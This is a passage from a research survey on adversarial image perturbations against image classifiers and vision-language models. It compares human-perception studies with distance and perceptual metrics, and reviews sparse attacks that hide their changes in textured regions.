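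Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran the closest test in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limiting the sum of all changes to an ImageNet photograph to 5,100 grid steps. Without a further limit, an attack called APGD-L1 uses much of this total on large changes to relatively few values. When they also capped each change at 4 steps, the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 fell only from 89% to 85%. The median LPIPS distance fell by 68%, and DISTS, another learned measure, fell by 62%. Capping a second attack's changes at 8 steps reduced these distances by 38% and 33%.

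LPIPS seems to penalise a concentrated change more than the same total change spread thinly, at least in these tests. Shirian and colleagues caution that lower scores do not show that people cannot see the change. They also could not always spread the change out. On adversarially trained XCiT networks, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap they tried.

appliedAI's *perceptual metrics* argues that perceptual similarity metrics are unsuitable for comparing attacks because adversarial images can fool the metrics as well as the classifiers. Sen and colleagues found a related problem when they measured distance in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. Viewers first noticed scattered red dots on a photograph of a macaw at a network distance of 1.8, but noticed a projected gradient descent perturbation only at 13.6. This suggests that such a measure can exaggerate how visible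 adversarial noise is, although the result is close to a worst case because the attack targeted Inception v3 itself.

### Whether people can still name the object

Experiments have tested whether people can still name the object, whether they can see a difference from the original, and whether they can pick out the altered image. These questions are easy to confuse. A digit covered in white specks, for example, may be perfectly readable even though the change is obvious.

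Papernot and colleagues tested only recognition. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. (Their three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, which adds up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

The group of 74 saw unaltered MNIST images. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. The group of 184 saw 1,707 images in which the saliency map attack had whitened varying numbers of pixels. When less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, they recognised 95% of the images as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that threshold, they named only 71% correctly. The threshold is 112 pixels, well above the average of about 32 that a successful attack needed.

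The group of 203 people saw 5,355 images made with different step sizes. They named images with steps of up to 0.7 in either direction about as accurately as the originals. Full steps lowered accuracy to about 90%, so extreme values made digits slightly harder to read.

Papernot and colleagues did not ask participants whether they saw a perturbation, so their experiment doesn't support their conclusion that humans cannot perceive it. A simple program could detect it, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered digits than in ordinary ones.

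The usual distances do not determine what people recognise in an image either. According to Sen and colleagues' summary, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed that people may name two altered thumbnails differently even when both are the same L0, L2 or L∞ distance from the original.

### When people notice a change

Sen and colleagues measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects. They altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, using ten methods. Participants started from the original and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one increment at a time, stopping when the picture first looked different. They could go back and check.

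Eight of the ten alterations moved the selected pixel values towards the other half of the range, by up to 128 levels. They covered one value, 288 values, a large square or the whole image. The other two used the directions of fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent attacks on Inception v3. Each participant also completed four trials with an obvious sudden change, to check that they were paying attention, and 42 of the 68 people recruited passed this check.

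The next table gives the median change at which these 42 people noticed a difference in the panda. The last four columns give the altered image's distances from the original at that point, some of them calculated from the medians. L3 is the Lp distance with p = 3.

| Alteration | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L3 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, red channel only | 288 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
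| Scattered pixels, all channels | 288 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole image, towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | nearly all | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 | 4 |

If a distance matched human vision, all five values in its column would be equal. The largest L1 value is 285 times the smallest. The ratio is about 14 for L∞, 9 for L2 and 3 for L3. Sen and colleagues also found that L3 fitted best over all their data, although still poorly.

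L2 distance and the size of the change per pixel rank sparse and dense changes in opposite orders, as they did in the calculation with one white pixel. People noticed 96 scattered pixels at a quarter of the L2 distance at which they noticed the sign perturbation, but each of those pixels had to change by 31 levels, compared with 4 for the sign perturbation.

The pattern of a dense change also matters. Moving the whole panda image towards mid-grey lowers its contrast smoothly, and people tolerated more than twice as much of this change as of the noise-like sign perturbation. They also noticed the large square before an equal change to the entire image, perhaps because the square's border stood out against the black and white fur.

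The position of the changes also had a large effect. In the cat image, people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median change of 37 levels when the values were around the eyes, and 62 levels when they were scattered at random. No Lp distance can capture this effect, because Lp distances ignore where the changes are.

In about half the trials with a single red value, the participant gave up at 128 levels without having seen anything. A white pixel on black involves all three channels and about twice the change, so it would be easier to spot, though the experiment does not show by how much. Raising every value by one level is well below any of the medians in the table.

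In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues reanalysed the data. For each measure they divided the largest just-noticeable distance by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1. Using medians, L3 scored best for the macaw and the cat, at about 12 and 11, while L∞ scored best for the panda, at 14. SSIM (subtracted from 1 to make it a distance) scored between about 12,000 and 57,000. The single-pixel alterations probably caused these high scores, since averaging over thousands of windows almost removes their effect on SSIM.

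In two cases, the common L∞ budget of 8 levels does not match what people notice. On the panda, people noticed the sign perturbation at 4 levels, so part of the permitted range is visible. On the cat, Inception v3 changed its label to "lynx" once a block of 8 by 12 pixels had changed by 20 levels, but people did not notice the block until 35. An attack between 20 and 35 levels would go unnoticed by a human viewer, and a defence that considered only the L∞ budget would not check for it.

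Viewers noticed projected gradient descent on the macaw at an RMS change of about 2 levels. The changes left by Bonnet and colleagues' loss-aware rounding on their example images for the ordinary ResNet-50 were much smaller, so nobody would be likely to see them. The changes that fooled ResNet-50R were several times larger than 2 levels and should be plainly visible. Bu and colleagues warn that retuning an attack to survive rounding can make it less efficient or more visible, but a person probably couldn't notice the Carlini–Wagner attack's increase from 0.31 to 0.62 levels.

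The experiment used only three photographs. Its sparse alterations were not real attacks and stopped at 128 levels, so they do not reproduce the black, white and brightly coloured pixels that few-pixel attacks leave. Participants also watched the change grow from a known original. Someone checking uploaded pictures would normally have no original for comparison and might miss changes that these participants noticed.

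### Whether people can pick out the altered image

More recent tests are closer to the checker's situation. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Participants sorted 50 images, half of them attacked, into "perturbed" and "clean". They labeled 42% of the attacked images "perturbed" at an L∞ budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

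A low detection rate like this can mean that the attack is hard to see or that people rarely flagged anything, so it has to be compared with how often they wrongly flagged clean images. They did this more often at the smaller budget, which suggests that they were increasingly guessing.

In a second test, ten people each looked at 40 images and had to select the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They believed that half were clean, but all 40 came from attacks, ten from each of four methods. People selected 84% of the images made by AnyAttack, 54% of those made by SSA-CWA, and about 30% for each of the other two. Because everyone had to select half the images, the rates average about 50% however visible the perturbations are, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect them. All four methods had the same budget of 16 levels, so the ranking does show that the budget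 alone did not determine how suspicious an image looked.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses a design better suited to finding a threshold. Each participant judged ten bird photographs in five versions, for a total of 50 pictures. One version was unaltered, and the other four were attacked with L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Comparing how often participants flagged the pictures at each budget with how often they flagged unaltered ones can show where detection rises above chance.

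These tests all used dense perturbations. No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown viewers sparse and dense attacks on the same photographs, though one may exist. The scattered-dot results from 2019 are still the closest to a direct comparison, but they concern artificial dots.

### Hiding changes in busy areas

Some sparse attacks try to avoid conspicuous dots by choosing where to make changes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, limit how far each pixel may move according to its immediate surroundings. For each colour channel, the limit works like this:

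1. Take the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and compute the standard deviation of the three values on the 0–1 scale.
2. Do the same with the neighbours above and below.
3. Take the square root of the smaller result, and call it σ.
4. Allow the value x to become any value from (1 − κσ)x to (1 + κσ)x, where κ is a constant.

Suppose a stored value of 150 has neighbours of 130 and 170 to the sides and 145 and 155 above and below. The vertical standard deviation is the smaller, at 4.1 levels, or 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. σ is the square root of this, about 0.127. The value may move by κσ times itself, which is about 7.6 levels with κ = 0.4, the paper's setting for CIFAR-10.

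In a flat area σ is zero, so the pixel cannot change. The same is true along a clean vertical edge, where the values above and below are equal, because people easily spot a break in a straight edge. The attack applies a single multiplier to all three channels, which mostly changes a pixel's brightness rather than its hue. Multiplying also keeps black pixels in colour images black, so this attack could not make the white dot from the opening example.

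The limits of each pixel's range seldom fall on whole levels, so one version of the attack, which tries only those two limits, must still round its values.

In Croce and Hein's example photograph, an unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and left obvious dots, while the restricted attack changed 2.7% and left no visible trace. The number of changed pixels was therefore a poor guide to visibility, although they judged visibility themselves from their figures rather than using a panel of viewers.

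The restriction weakens the attack considerably. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 88% accuracy, the unrestricted CornerSearch attack reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels. When allowed to change up to 100 pixels, the restricted version of CornerSearch reduced accuracy only to 52.4%, and a restricted version of projected gradient descent reduced it to 27.6%. Few-pixel attacks evidently get much of their strength from changes large enough to see.

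*GreedyFool* (2020) uses a learned distortion map, rather than a fixed formula, to estimate where changes are hard to see. A generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other, produces the map. The attack picks pixels using the gradient and the map, then drops those that contribute little, a step that JSMA lacks.

Heshmati and colleagues also argue that minimising only the number of changed pixels often produces perceptible results. They add a penalty on the largest changes, which adapts to each image without a preset limit. But the penalty for a change of a given size is the same in a clear sky as in grass, so it controls how bright the dots are, while the classifier's gradient determines where they appear.

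### Sparse and smooth perturbations

An attack can also use a compromise between a few large changes and many small ones. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) did this in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* by varying p between 1 and 2. One change of 100 levels and a hundred changes of 1 level both have an L1 distance of 100. As p rises, the single change stays at 100, while the spread-out change falls to about 27 at p = 1.4 and 10 at p = 2. Raising p therefore favors perturbations that are spread over more pixels.

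The experiments covered nine kinds of network and four image datasets. For each value of p, the budget was chosen to reduce accuracy to a third of its normal level, so that all the attacks were about equally effective. Sparsity was measured with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, which is 0 when all changes are equal and 1 when only one value changes. Smoothness was measured by how much blurring altered the perturbation, or by how well each pixel followed the local slope.

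When every measure was scaled to run from 0 to 1, the worst score was highest at a p of about 1.3 for convolutional networks and typically 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. Smoothness stopped improving at about p = 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8.

Sparsity peaked near 1.3 rather than at 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of algorithm, because the method they used above 1 does not work at exactly 1. Their smoothness measures also depend on the size of the perturbation. Halving every change in a perturbation halves its deviation from the blurred copy, so it counts as smoother. Some of the apparent gain in smoothness may therefore reflect smaller changes.

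After adversarial training, successful attacks under an Lp distance with p near 1 had to alter almost the whole image, even though this distance is most associated with sparse perturbations.

No human viewers took part, so the range from 1.3 to 1.5 describes a compromise between two computed properties, not the least visible attack. In 2019, the distance that best matched what people noticed had p = 3. This value is outside the range Duhme and colleagues tested, and it penalises isolated large changes more heavily than any distance in that range.
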